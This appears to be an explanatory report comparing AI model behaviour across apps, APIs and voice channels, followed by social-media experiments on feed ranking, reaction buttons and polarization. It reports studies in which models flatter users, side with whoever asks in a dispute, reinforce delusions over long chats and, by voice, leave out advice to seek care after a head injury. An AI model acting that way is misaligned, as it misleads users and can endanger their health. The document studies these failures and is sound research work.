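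xAI stopped Grok's public account from replying, but users could still talk to it in a private tab, according to KEYT. This prevented further public posts, but it doesn't show that the private version was unaffected. To find out how much the thread contributed, xAI would have needed to give the same model the same instructions and final request, with and without the hostile posts above it.

Migliarini and colleagues also found occasional weak safety behavior in Grok's public threads, though an automated check flagged only 0.09% of its replies.

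### What private exchange protects and hides

Private chats let people ask questions they wouldn't ask in front of others. In the shared accounts covered by Chen and colleagues' review, people left out sensitive details, rewrote prompts, deleted their history or stopped using the account because others might look. In some families, parents read their children's conversations or screened their prompts. Some of this supervision may be justified, but a child who expects it may not ask about bullying or an embarrassing symptom.

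If someone hides part of a problem from the other people on the account, the model also lacks that information, and its advice may be wrong as a result. Privacy can therefore improve an answer by letting the user describe the problem more honestly.

A private chat with an assistant also excludes people who could correct its answer. Suppose someone tells an assistant that a roommate is lazy and never cleans. The roommate might have been working night shifts or might have cleaned the kitchen that morning, but the model has only the user's account. In the experiment on personal conflicts described earlier, the endorsing model made people less willing to repair the relationship, and nobody in those chats could speak for the other person. When two people discuss their disagreement in private, each can still object.

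Inviting the roommate into the chat would add the missing facts, but it could also reveal what the user said in confidence. If the roommate owns the apartment, the assistant might become reluctant to criticize them, as many of the agents did when disagreement had a downside. Posting the exchange publicly would expose even more, and the evidence from X suggests that hardly anyone might read it. Useful correction depends less on how many people could read the answer than on whether someone who knows the facts sees it and feels free to challenge it.

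A product could support this by letting the user share one answer with a chosen person, showing the user exactly what that person will see, and keeping the rest of the chat and any stored memories private. The assistant could then use the other person's comments to revise its advice. When it has heard only one side of a dispute, it can also say so and ask the user what the other person would disagree with, which doesn't replace hearing from that person but involves no loss of privacy.

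## The same model through an app, a programming interface and a voice channel

People can reach a model through a consumer app, an API or a voice channel, each of which is called a deployment surface. Most people use apps, but researchers usually test models through the API, where a program can send thousands of questions cheaply. If a model behaves differently in the app, those tests may not reflect what most people experience.

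### What a product adds

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, break the path from question to answer into layers. These are the ones most likely to affect behavior:

| Layer | In an app | Through an API |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The company's hidden system prompt | Whatever the developer writes, or nothing |
| Context | May include memories and earlier turns | Whatever the developer sends |
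| Routing | The company may switch between models | The developer names a model |
| Settings | The company sets randomness and reasoning effort | The developer can often change them |
| Tools | The app may search the web by itself | Usually off unless the developer turns them on |
| Output | The company may filter or reformat the reply | The developer receives the raw reply |

Someone who chooses GPT-4o in the ChatGPT app could receive some replies from another model. In 2025 OpenAI said it might route sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or to a model that reasons before answering. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found no indication that this happens when a developer requests GPT-4o through the API.

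Some voice systems turn speech into text, give the text to a language model and read its reply aloud. A transcription error changes the question the model receives, and the transcript leaves out the speaker's tone. Other systems take in and produce sound directly, which preserves the tone but may require a different model from the one in the text app.

### Personal conflicts in four apps

For *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) collected 57,000 replies from ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Their prompts came from the forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They sent each prompt once through the API with default settings and three times through the app, each time in a new conversation. For every model except ChatGPT, they also sent it through the API at temperature zero.

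Cheng and colleagues measured social sycophancy, the tendency to protect a user's self-image when criticism is called for. In one of their examples, described by The Decoder, someone hung their trash on a tree in a park without trash cans and asked if that was okay. The top-voted human answer was that visitors to a park without cans are expected to take their trash home. GPT-4o's answer was that the intention to clean up was "commendable" and that it was unfortunate the park had no bins.

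The praise is *validation*, which affirms the user's feelings or actions. Blaming the missing bins is *framing*, because GPT-4o accepted the user's view of the problem without questioning it. *Indirectness* means softening criticism, for example by only suggesting that a bag might be handy next time. The fourth kind, *moral sycophancy*, takes two conversations to detect. If a park keeper asked whether it was wrong to complain about the trash, and the model also told the keeper they had done nothing wrong, it would be siding with whoever asked.

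For the first three kinds of sycophancy, Klem and Peters used 1,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault, and GPT-4o labeled the replies. For moral sycophancy, they used 1,000 pairs of posts that described the same conflict from opposite sides. The model had to give a verdict without an explanation, and they counted a pair as sycophantic if the model cleared both people.

The table shows the percentage of sycophantic results through the API, followed by the percentage in the app.

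| Model | Validation | Indirectness | Framing | Moral sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 96.2 → 96.4 | 74.8 → 92.3 | 62.8 → 92.7 | 20.4 → 44.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.5 → 92.7 | 33.1 → 64.3 | 44.9 → 59.9 | 22.1 → 38.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.4 → 89.3 | 39.4 → 60.6 | 63.4 → 58.9 | 11.1 → 20.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.7 → 89.8 | 40.3 → 45.9 | 62.0 → 63.1 | 82.3 → 43.0 |

Every difference is statistically significant except those for validation in ChatGPT and DeepSeek and for framing in DeepSeek. The apps were generally more sycophantic, but they were slightly less so on framing in Gemini and far less so on moral sycophancy in DeepSeek.

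For framing, 92.7% of ChatGPT's replies were sycophantic in the app and 62.8% through the API, so sycophantic replies were about one and a half times as common in the app. The odds of a sycophantic reply were about 12.7 (0.927/0.073) in the app and 1.69 (0.628/0.372) through the API. Dividing the unrounded odds gives an odds ratio of 7.56, with a 95% interval from 6.22 to 9.20. This was the largest odds ratio among those that showed more sycophancy in the app.

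When Klem and Peters analyzed the three rounds of app replies separately, they reached the same conclusion in every round for 15 of the 16 comparisons. Setting the API's temperature to zero didn't change which differences were significant.

The percentages for the first three kinds of sycophancy are less trustworthy than the differences between app and API, because GPT-4o labeled replies as sycophantic more readily than people did. In 83 replies where two human annotators agreed about framing sycophancy, they found it in 30% and GPT-4o found it in 52%. The comparison between app and API is still sound if GPT-4o made the same errors on both, but Klem and Peters didn't report its accuracy separately for each. The measure of moral sycophancy avoids this problem because it depends only on the models' verdicts.

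On the moral test, a model that clears almost everyone of wrongdoing would score close to 100% even if it ignored who was asking. That could explain part of DeepSeek's 82.3% through the API. Describing the same conflicts in the third person would help separate leniency from siding with the user.

Klem and Peters suggest that DeepSeek's reversal may partly reflect a Chinese emphasis on social harmony, which consistent moral judgments could support. But the same Chinese company built both the app and the API, so culture alone can't explain why they differ.

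### Can hidden instructions explain the gap?

Klem and Peters think the apps' system prompts may encourage warmth and, with it, sycophancy. Wang and colleagues came closer to testing this. They ran the moral test on 100 pairs, five times per model, through the API and in the app. They then repeated the API test with system prompts that had circulated online as the apps' own.

| Moral sycophancy | API | API with the circulated prompt | App |
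|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 32.4% | 43.5% | 29.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 15.2% | 26.6% | 24.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.0% | 24.1% | 33.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.8% | 12.0% | 31.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 14.2% | 44.1% | 33.2% |

If the system prompt caused the whole difference and the circulated copies were accurate, the last two columns would match. They nearly do for GPT-5.4. But adding the prompt moved Gemini's sycophancy rate past the app's, hardly changed Claude Sonnet's and lowered Claude Opus's, even though the Claude Opus app was more sycophantic than the API. Across nine tests of sycophancy, bias, knowledge and reasoning, adding the prompts reduced the average gap between app and API only from 6.5 to 6.4 points.

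The real system prompts could still explain the difference, because the leaked copies may have been incomplete or out of date. But the result shows that outside researchers can't reliably imitate an app by pasting a leaked prompt into the API. Changing the randomness of the replies didn't significantly affect accuracy on either of the two tests where the researchers tried it. Changing the reasoning effort had a significant effect in only one of eight comparisons.

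Wang and colleagues, like Klem and Peters, found that the Claude Sonnet and Gemini apps are more morally sycophantic than their APIs. But for GPT-5.3, Klem and Peters found a 24-point increase in the app, while Wang and colleagues found a 3-point decrease that wasn't statistically significant. The reason for this difference is unclear. Wang and colleagues used fewer posts and tested through ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, which may have had different settings. Both teams used an API endpoint called "gpt-5.3-chat-latest", and OpenAI can change the model behind that name.

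The apps differed from the API in more than sycophancy. Across nine tests, including the one for sycophancy, accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points lower in the app than through the API. On WinoGrande, a set of questions about what a missing word refers to, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 94.0% through the API and 75.0% in ChatGPT. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave psychological questionnaires to seven models and found that answers through the API indicated less hostility, so the apps are not simply friendlier versions of the same models.

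### Twenty turns about delusions and conspiracies

Kirgis and colleagues studied longer conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5. They used 14 opening messages about topics such as vaccine conspiracies, signs of mania and whether AI is conscious. Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user for 20 turns. The researchers ran each scenario with both models through both routes, for a total of 56 conversations.

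Two research assistants read every reply and marked the behaviors they saw, with a strength from 1 to 3. A reply could contain several examples of the same behavior. These are the average totals per turn, with standard errors in parentheses:

| Model and route | Sycophancy | Reinforcing delusions | Referring the user to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, API | 1.98 (0.45) | 6.59 (0.84) | 0.02 (0.01) |
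| GPT-4o, app | 1.66 (0.25) | 3.57 (0.71) | 0.81 (0.37) |
| GPT-5, API | 0.77 (0.26) | 1.02 (0.40) | 1.50 (0.44) |
| GPT-5, app | 0.78 (0.17) | 1.06 (0.25) | 0.85 (0.27) |

GPT-4o was more sycophantic through the API, which is the opposite of the usual result in Klem and Peters' study. But the difference is only 0.32. If the two averages are independent, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{0.45^2+0.25^2}\approx 0.51,$$

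so the result could easily be due to chance. The two assistants' sycophancy scores also correlated only weakly (0.21). The difference in reinforcing delusions is much clearer. It is 3.02, about 2.7 times its standard error.

The studies also measured different behavior. Kirgis and colleagues counted mainly open praise. Klem and Peters counted softened criticism, accepted assumptions and inconsistent verdicts, all of which a model can produce without praising anyone. Klem and Peters also tested newer models on single posts about ordinary quarrels, while Kirgis and colleagues simulated users who became more involved in strange beliefs over 20 turns.

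The topic may have mattered because an app's safety layers can respond to signs of a crisis. A user who believes elevators are obeying their thoughts might trigger a safety instruction or a switch to another model, but a user complaining about a roommate probably wouldn't. GPT-4o referred users to help much more often in the app than through the API, which fits this explanation, although Kirgis and colleagues couldn't see which layers were active. GPT-5 made more referrals through the API, so the direction of even this difference varied between models.

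The API results also changed over time. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 API results for GPT-5 with results from August on the same 14 opening messages. In August, an endpoint with the same name had produced about ten times as much harmful behavior as helpful behavior. By October, the ratio had roughly reversed. A researcher who tested the API in August and the app in October could have mistaken this change for an effect of the app.

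In a later study, *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem between model versions. They sent 50 patients' questions to two models through ChatGPT and the API, three times each. With GPT-5.3, 98% of app replies invited the user to continue, by asking for information or offering more help, compared with 71% of API replies. With GPT-5.4, the figures were 67% in the app and 99% through the API. The medical concepts in the replies differed much less between the two routes. An app can therefore change how often a model invites the user to continue while leaving most of the advice intact, and this effect can reverse in the next version.

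### An injury described by voice and in text

Missing advice matters more when the user may be hurt. In *Not the Same Protector*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok responded to one account of an injury. In about 120 words, the speaker described a quarrel over something used without permission, which led to pushing, a fall down the stairs and a bump on the forehead. The account didn't say how serious the injury was. Under UK medical guidance, people who ask for advice because they have any concern after a head injury should be encouraged to seek immediate medical advice, so the models had good reason to recommend it.

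The researchers typed the account into each text app and played recordings of it to each voice app. They also sent recordings through the APIs, except Claude's, which didn't accept audio. They instead sent Claude's API a transcript with measurements of features such as pitch and pauses. They collected 30 replies per model in each condition.

| Model | Advised medical care, text app | Advised medical care, voice app | Median words, text app | Median words, voice app |
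|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 30 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 217 | 76 |
| Gemini | 30 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 404 | 44 |
| GPT | 30 of 30 | 21 of 30 | 118 | 113 |
| Grok | 30 of 30 | 10 of 30 | 388 | 42 |

All four models also recommended medical care in every API reply. Claude and Gemini each dropped from 30 to 25, which is borderline evidence for either model alone, since a difference that large would occur by chance about 5% of the time. The drops for GPT and Grok are much too large to attribute to chance, and all four models changed in the same direction.

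Shorter replies don't fully explain the missing advice to see a doctor. Three models gave much shorter answers by voice, but GPT's median length was almost the same in both apps, and it still left out the advice nine times by voice. Gemini's API replies had a median of only 45 words, and all 30 included the advice, so it fits easily into a short reply.

Although GPT's medians were similar, its voice replies had a median of 140 words when they included the advice and only 26 when they didn't. Lee and colleagues interpret this as a choice about how to use the turn rather than a limit on its length, because GPT often gave long replies by voice. A fixed limit is therefore unlikely, but length could still matter, because whatever kept some replies short may also have led GPT to omit the advice.

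The test ended after one reply, so some short replies may have been the start of a longer exchange. In conversation, it can be sensible to ask whether someone is dizzy before telling them what to do. GPT asked about the user's safety or condition in 15 voice replies, compared with 4 in text. No model asked such a question in any of the 120 API replies. The API replies were thus more reliable at giving medical advice but worse at finding out what had happened. The researchers would have to continue the conversation for a few turns to learn whether the models were delaying advice or omitting it.

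The voice apps also received different information, because ten people recorded the account and their accents, background noise and emotion could have affected the replies. A company could isolate the effect of speaking the answer by giving one model the same transcript and changing only whether the model is told its reply will appear as text or sound. It could isolate the effect of audio input by keeping the output as text and switching the input between a recording and its transcript.

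### Comparing products and comparing design choices

Lee and colleagues' API results are especially difficult to compare with their app results because several of the models differed. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered through the API, while Gemini 3.5 Flash answered in the apps. The API tests of GPT and Grok also used special audio models. The researchers collected GPT's app replies through Work, a part of ChatGPT meant for tasks rather than ordinary chat.

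Klem and Peters matched the models' names more closely, as did Wang and colleagues, but nobody outside the companies can confirm that the same weights ran in both places. If a company uses a compressed copy of a model in its app, researchers could mistake an effect of the compression for an effect of the system prompt.

These experiments therefore compare whole products. Two teams, using separate samples, found that the Claude app was more morally sycophantic than Anthropic's API in spring 2026, but their results don't show that the app's hidden instructions, or any other single feature, caused the difference. To identify the cause, a company would have to start with its complete app, remove one layer at a time and send the same prompts to each version. It should also test some layers in combination, because a safety filter might matter only when the system prompt encourages warmth.

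Someone choosing between products may not need to know why they behave differently. When a person asks for advice about a quarrel, every layer affects the answer, and comparing whole products measures that combined effect. But a developer trying to fix a problem needs to know which layer causes it, because rewriting a system prompt won't help if the cause is routing.

### Testing what people use

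Most research on sycophancy has not tested consumer apps. Klem and Peters cite a review, co-written by Peters, in which 96% of 113 studies relied mainly on APIs. Those studies are weak evidence of how often people encounter sycophancy in an app, but they can show how a model responds to a controlled change, such as adding a memory profile to its input. They are also relevant to companies that build on the API, although each company adds its own instructions and the resulting product needs its own test.

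Researchers can't correct for the difference between API and app results by adding a fixed number of points to every model's API result. In Klem and Peters' study, adding 15 points to the API rate of moral sycophancy would bring Claude Sonnet's close to its app's rate, but would raise DeepSeek's to 97%, while its app's rate was 43%. Model rankings also differ between the API and the app. On Wang and colleagues' moral test, the correlation between the seven models' API and app rankings was only 0.50, so a buyer who relied on API results could choose the wrong product.

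Testing through an app takes much longer than testing through the API. To avoid overloading the services, Wang and colleagues sent at most 150 questions every three hours. At that rate, the 36,000 app replies in Klem and Peters' study would take 30 days of nonstop collection. Companies may also block automated browsers or forbid them in their terms of service. A practical compromise is to search for problems through the API and then check a smaller sample of prompts in the app, including some that seemed safe through the API, because some problems appear only in the app.

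Researchers should run both tests at the same time and repeat them after updates. They should record the account type, settings and date as well as the model's name. Products that people speak to also need spoken tests that last several turns. Most of the app tests described here used fresh conversations without stored memories, so the results may not hold for someone who has used the same account for years.

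Pu and colleagues want regulators to require developers of consumer health AI to give researchers an API that reproduces the consumer product. This would let outsiders test the app's real instructions, routing and safety layers at scale. If researchers could also switch the layers off individually, they could find which one caused a problem. Companies might object that this would expose trade secrets or help people evade safety filters, but they could let approved researchers run the tests without seeing the hidden instructions.

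## What platform experiments show about format and polarization

Researchers have changed what people see on social media, how long their posts can be and which buttons they can press, then measured how people responded. Most of these experiments involve no conversational AI, but they measure how a format affects people's political feelings and opinions over days or months, which few chatbot studies have done.

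A format can lead people to see or write more angry and uncivil posts. It can also increase affective polarization (dislike and distrust of people on the other political side) or change opinions on issues such as immigration. One of these effects can occur without the others. For example, someone who reads insults about the other party every day may come to dislike its voters without changing their mind about taxes.

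### Ranking posts by engagement

A feed ranked by engagement favors posts that the platform predicts a user will like, reply to or linger over. A chronological feed shows the newest posts from accounts the user follows. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared the two on Twitter (now X) in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets from each feed for 806 US users, who then rated the tweets in random order.

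The table shows how tweets in the engagement feed differed from those in the chronological feed, in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely ratings vary. If ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 SD means the average tweet in one feed is angrier than about 68% of the tweets in the other.

| Rating | Difference in the engagement feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
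| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The engagement feed therefore showed people angrier political tweets than they would have seen from the accounts they followed, and people wanted these tweets less. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the engagement feed increased time spent on the platform, so people can evidently spend more time on a feed without wanting more of its political content.

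Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed made up of the tweets that each user most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The simulation could choose from only about 20 tweets per user, half of them from the engagement feed, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side to include.

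Immediately after reading each tweet, the users reported how it made them feel about the other side. These reports don't show whether the feeling lasted, or whether an ordinary session of scrolling would have the same effect as rating 20 tweets one at a time.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested longer exposure by reordering people's real feeds on X. The 1,256 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, installed a browser extension that intercepted the feed before it appeared. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, social distrust and support for undemocratic practices. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile.

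The researchers left the feeds unchanged for three days, then altered them for a week in the summer of 2024. One experiment moved hostile posts far down the feed, and the other added extra hostile posts that matched the participant's own politics. Each experiment had a control group with an unaltered feed. The table shows how the groups with altered feeds differed from their control groups, with feelings measured on scales from 0 to 100.

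| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Warmth towards the other party, while scrolling | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Anger, while scrolling | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, while scrolling | −3.68 | +4.38 |

All of these differences in feelings are statistically significant. The effects on anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey, but the effects on warmth remained. Piccardi and colleagues compare the two effects on warmth to about three years of change in how Americans feel about the other party, but their size is uncertain. The 95% interval for the group that saw fewer hostile posts runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero or almost twice the estimate. The final survey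 came right after the experiment, so nobody knows how long the warmth lasted.

Few participants seem to have guessed what was happening. Almost three quarters said the extension hadn't affected their experience on X, which makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

Increasing hostile posts by about a quarter cooled people's feelings about as much as removing nearly all such posts warmed them. This might mean that adding hostility affects people more than removing it does. But the added posts always agreed with the participant's politics, whereas the removed ones could come from either side, so the two experiments weren't exact opposites.

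The researchers found no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts, and suggest that a platform could reduce hostility at little commercial cost. However, people who saw fewer hostile posts reposted 0.46% of what they saw, compared with 0.74% in the control group. This drop of more than a third would matter to a platform if a larger study confirmed it.

### Replacing the whole ranking system

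Before the 2020 US election, Meta worked with outside academics, led by Natalie Stroud and Joshua Tucker, to test changes to Facebook and Instagram. UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* (2023) calls the project the most comprehensive research to date on social media in American democracy.

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the default one for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, but less uncivil content on Facebook. Neither affective nor issue polarization changed significantly.

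In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues kept the ranked feed but showed people fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. The experiment had 23,377 participants and lasted from late September to late December. Like-minded sources fell from 53.7% of what people saw to 36.2%. Sources with opposing politics rose by only about 7 points, because politically mixed or neutral sources made up most of the difference. People also became more likely to react to or comment on the like-minded posts they still saw.

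Nyhan and colleagues also found no measurable change in any of eight measures of attitudes, including affective polarization, extreme views and belief in false claims. They could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations.

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* describes a similar test with video. In three experiments on gun policy and the minimum wage, researchers varied how one-sided the recommendations were on an imitation of YouTube and found limited effects on polarization.

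An experiment on X produced a different result. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid 4,965 US users to spend about seven weeks in the summer of 2023 on either the ranked feed or the chronological one. About a quarter had already been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could study the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

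Users who switched on the algorithmic feed became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on an overall measure of opinions. For example, 25.2% found the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. A combined measure of affective polarization and party loyalty didn't change significantly in either direction.

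The table puts these experiments side by side. A dash means that the outcome was not among the main results.

| Experiment | Angry or uncivil posts | Affective polarization | Political opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement feed instead of chronological, Twitter (Milli and colleagues) | More | Worse feelings right after reading | – |
| Fewer hostile posts, X (Piccardi and colleagues) | 91% fewer | About 2 degrees warmer | – |
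| Chronological feed, Facebook and Instagram (Guess and colleagues) | Fewer on Facebook | No significant change | No significant change |
| Fewer like-minded sources, Facebook (Nyhan and colleagues) | Slightly fewer | No measurable change | No measurable change |
| Algorithm switched on, X (Gauthier and colleagues) | – | No significant change | More conservative |
| Algorithm switched off, X (Gauthier and colleagues) | – | No significant change | No significant change |

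### Why the experiments disagree

One explanation is that the two experiments changed people's exposure to hostility by very different amounts. In Nyhan and colleagues' experiment, uncivil posts fell from 3.15% of what people saw to 2.81%, or about one fewer per day. Participants in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment viewed an average of 158 posts a day, of which about 10.6% were hostile. Removing 91% of those would mean roughly 15 fewer per day for a typical participant. This comparison is rough because the two teams defined hostility differently, but the gap is large.

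Sample size can't explain Facebook's null results. Piccardi and colleagues compare the effect they found on X to three years of growing polarization. Cunningham, in *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, puts that growth at 1.1 SD over 40 years, or about 0.08 SD in three average years. Nyhan and colleagues' Facebook sample was large enough to detect a change in affective polarization of 0.019 SD, so an effect as large as the one on X would probably have shown up.

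A second explanation is that an algorithm's effects can persist after it is turned off. Gauthier and colleagues found that people who switched to the ranked feed began following more conservative political activists. In a chronological feed, these people would see 60% more posts from conservative accounts than people who had never switched. Turning the algorithm off would not remove those accounts. This could explain why switching it off changed nothing on X, and perhaps why the same was true on Facebook and Instagram, where nearly everyone had used a ranked feed for years before the experiment.

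The people who switched the algorithm on had previously chosen to avoid it, which complicates this explanation. They were older and better educated than the other users, and used X more for news. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences and got similar results, but these users may have differed in unmeasured ways, such as how much they like to control what they read.

The content matters too. X's algorithm showed people more conservative posts, more posts from activists and more entertainment, but fewer than half as many posts from news organizations. That mix could change opinions about Ukraine without making people angrier at the other party. Piccardi and colleagues specifically changed the hostile posts, which one would expect to influence feelings about opponents.

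Timing may explain some of the remaining difference. Milli and colleagues asked for a reaction to each tweet, whereas the Meta studies measured general attitudes weeks into the experiment, around a bitterly contested election. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn From the First Studies* argues that most people have stable attitudes about issues they consider important, so temporarily changing one source of information often has no measurable effect when their other sources stay the same.

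None of these experiments measures the effect of social media on a whole society. Cunningham, a former Facebook and Twitter economist, points out that they changed individual users' feeds for a few weeks but not the feeds of their friends and family. Cunningham estimates that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times larger than the effect in the Meta experiments, which was below 0.03 SD. Twenty times that effect would be at most 0.6 SD, a little over half of the growth in polarization over 40 years. Cunningham considers the results compatible with social media being responsible for all of that growth, but thinks this is unlikely because polarization was already growing 20 years before social media existed and many other countries with social media haven't had a similar increase.

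### What reaction buttons teach people

Platforms use reactions to rank posts, so hostile posts may spread because people react to them. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* reports that posts about the other political side drew especially many comments and reactions on Facebook. The most popular reaction across its studies was "angry." Facebook had given comments and reactions more weight in its ranking, hoping to bring people closer together, but the change may have promoted hostile posts.

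Reactions can also change what people write next. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, analyzed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. People whose outraged tweets received more likes and shares than usual were more likely to express outrage later. The tweets alone can't rule out other causes, such as a news event that angered both the users and their followers. The researchers therefore controlled the feedback in two experiments with 240 participants in a simulated network, and the results again pointed to learning from rewards. This evidence is about angry posts, and someone who learns that outrage earns likes may write more of it without feeling any angrier at the other party.

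The label on a button can influence how people use it. *Like, recommend, or respect?* (Stroud, Muddiman and Scacco, 2017) compared three button labels in the comment section of a news site. When people disagreed politically with a comment, they were in some cases more willing to press "Respect" than the other buttons. "Like" suggests agreement, but a reader can respect an argument without accepting its conclusion. The experiment measured clicks, so it doesn't show that people felt more respect for their opponents.

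Globig, Holtz and Sharot (2023), in *Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms to halt the spread of misinformation*, gave people "trust" and "distrust" buttons. Across six experiments with 951 participants, people's use of these buttons tracked the truth of a post better than their use of "like" and "dislike" did. When people received trust and distrust as feedback on what they shared, they also shared a higher proportion of true posts relative to false ones. The researchers suggest that less misinformation could reduce polarization, but these experiments didn't test that.

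Chatbot developers could adopt both ideas with little effort. For example, a product could replace its thumbs up with separate buttons for "I agree" and "This helped me think." Developers could easily test whether people use the two buttons differently. It would be harder to find out whether training a model on the second button makes it less sycophantic, since people may feel that a reply helped them think because it agreed with them.

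### Longer posts and threaded comments

In November 2017 Twitter doubled the tweet limit from 140 to 280 characters. In *Brevity is the Soul of Twitter*, Jaidka, Zhou and Lelkes (2019) analyzed 358,242 replies to US politicians from January 2017 to March 2018, looking for a break in the trend when the limit changed. Replies became less uncivil, more polite and more constructive, although they became less empathetic and respectful over time.

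A tight character limit may force people to cut courtesies and explanations from a disagreement and keep the insults. But everyone received the longer limit at about the same time, so the study had no control group, and other events that month could have affected how people wrote to politicians. The study also measured only the language of the tweets, not whether the people writing more politely had come to like their opponents.

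Threading affects who answers whom. *To Thread or Not to Thread* (Aragón, Gómez and Kaltenbrunner, 2017) examines Menéame, a Spanish site where people discuss news stories. The site replaced a chronological list of comments with threads in which each reply appears under the comment it answers. After the change, users were more likely to reply to people who had replied to them. This makes a discussion more like a conversation, but it isn't evidence of less hostility, since people can also trade insults.

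### Private conversations between opponents

In *Reducing political polarization in the United States with a mobile chat platform*, Combs, Tierney and colleagues (2023) tested a format with no audience or likes. They paid Democrats and Republicans to discuss a divisive policy issue in an anonymous, private chat with someone from the other party. A comparison group wrote an essay on the same questions. Polarization fell substantially among people who chatted, and it fell more when the conversations were civil.

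The comparison with the essay group is good evidence that talking to an opponent has an effect beyond thinking about the issue, but it doesn't show which feature of the format was responsible. The chats were private, anonymous and one-on-one, and the participants were paid volunteers. To test privacy alone, researchers would have to let some pairs talk in public under otherwise the same conditions. The link with civility is also only a correlation, since people who were more open to the other side may already have been more polite.

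### Searching and asking for advice

People can chat with an AI about a topic without anyone from the other side present, and they may choose questions that favor their own view. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) compared people who researched controversial topics with a conventional search engine and people who used a conversational one built on a language model. The conversational group asked more one-sided questions, and the bias grew when the researchers made the model share the user's opinion.

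This is selective exposure, the tendency to look for information that supports what one already believes. A list of search results usually includes some pages the user wouldn't have asked for. In a conversation, each question builds on the previous answer, so a slight bias at the start can determine what the user learns later.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested whether an agreeable chatbot pushes people further in the direction they already lean. The study included 1,510 US adults and 10,019 conversations. Each participant worked through 10 of 30 decision problems, such as how much money to invest in stocks, how much to give to a stranger and whether to support a policy that raises both incomes and inflation. Participants first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to decide without help, chat with an ordinary AI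 for up to four minutes, or chat with one instructed to make them feel confident about their leaning.

Conlon and Schwardmann measured whether the chats pushed apart the people who leaned in opposite directions. For the ordinary chatbot, the change in the gap between them was

$$\Delta = \beta_{\text{up}} - \beta_{\text{down}} = -0.113 - 0.103 = -0.216,$$

where $\beta_{\text{up}}$ is the effect on people leaning towards a higher number, such as a larger investment, and $\beta_{\text{down}}$ is the effect on those leaning towards a lower one. Each group moved about a tenth of a standard deviation towards the other.

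| | No chat | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the AI's arguments that supported the user's leaning | – | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between the two groups' choices (SD) | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, yet it narrowed the gap by about a fifth. Of 249 researchers who made a prediction, 82% had expected the chats to widen the gap. With the more sycophantic chatbot, choices were about as far apart as with no chat at all.

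Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and discount it. If you know that a friend always rates restaurants one star too high, you can treat five stars as four and not be misled. But if the friend starts adding two stars, you will be misled until you notice. Similarly, people may have adjusted for the ordinary chatbot's usual level of agreement but not for the extra agreement in the other version. Choices converged less among people who rarely use AI, which fits this explanation.

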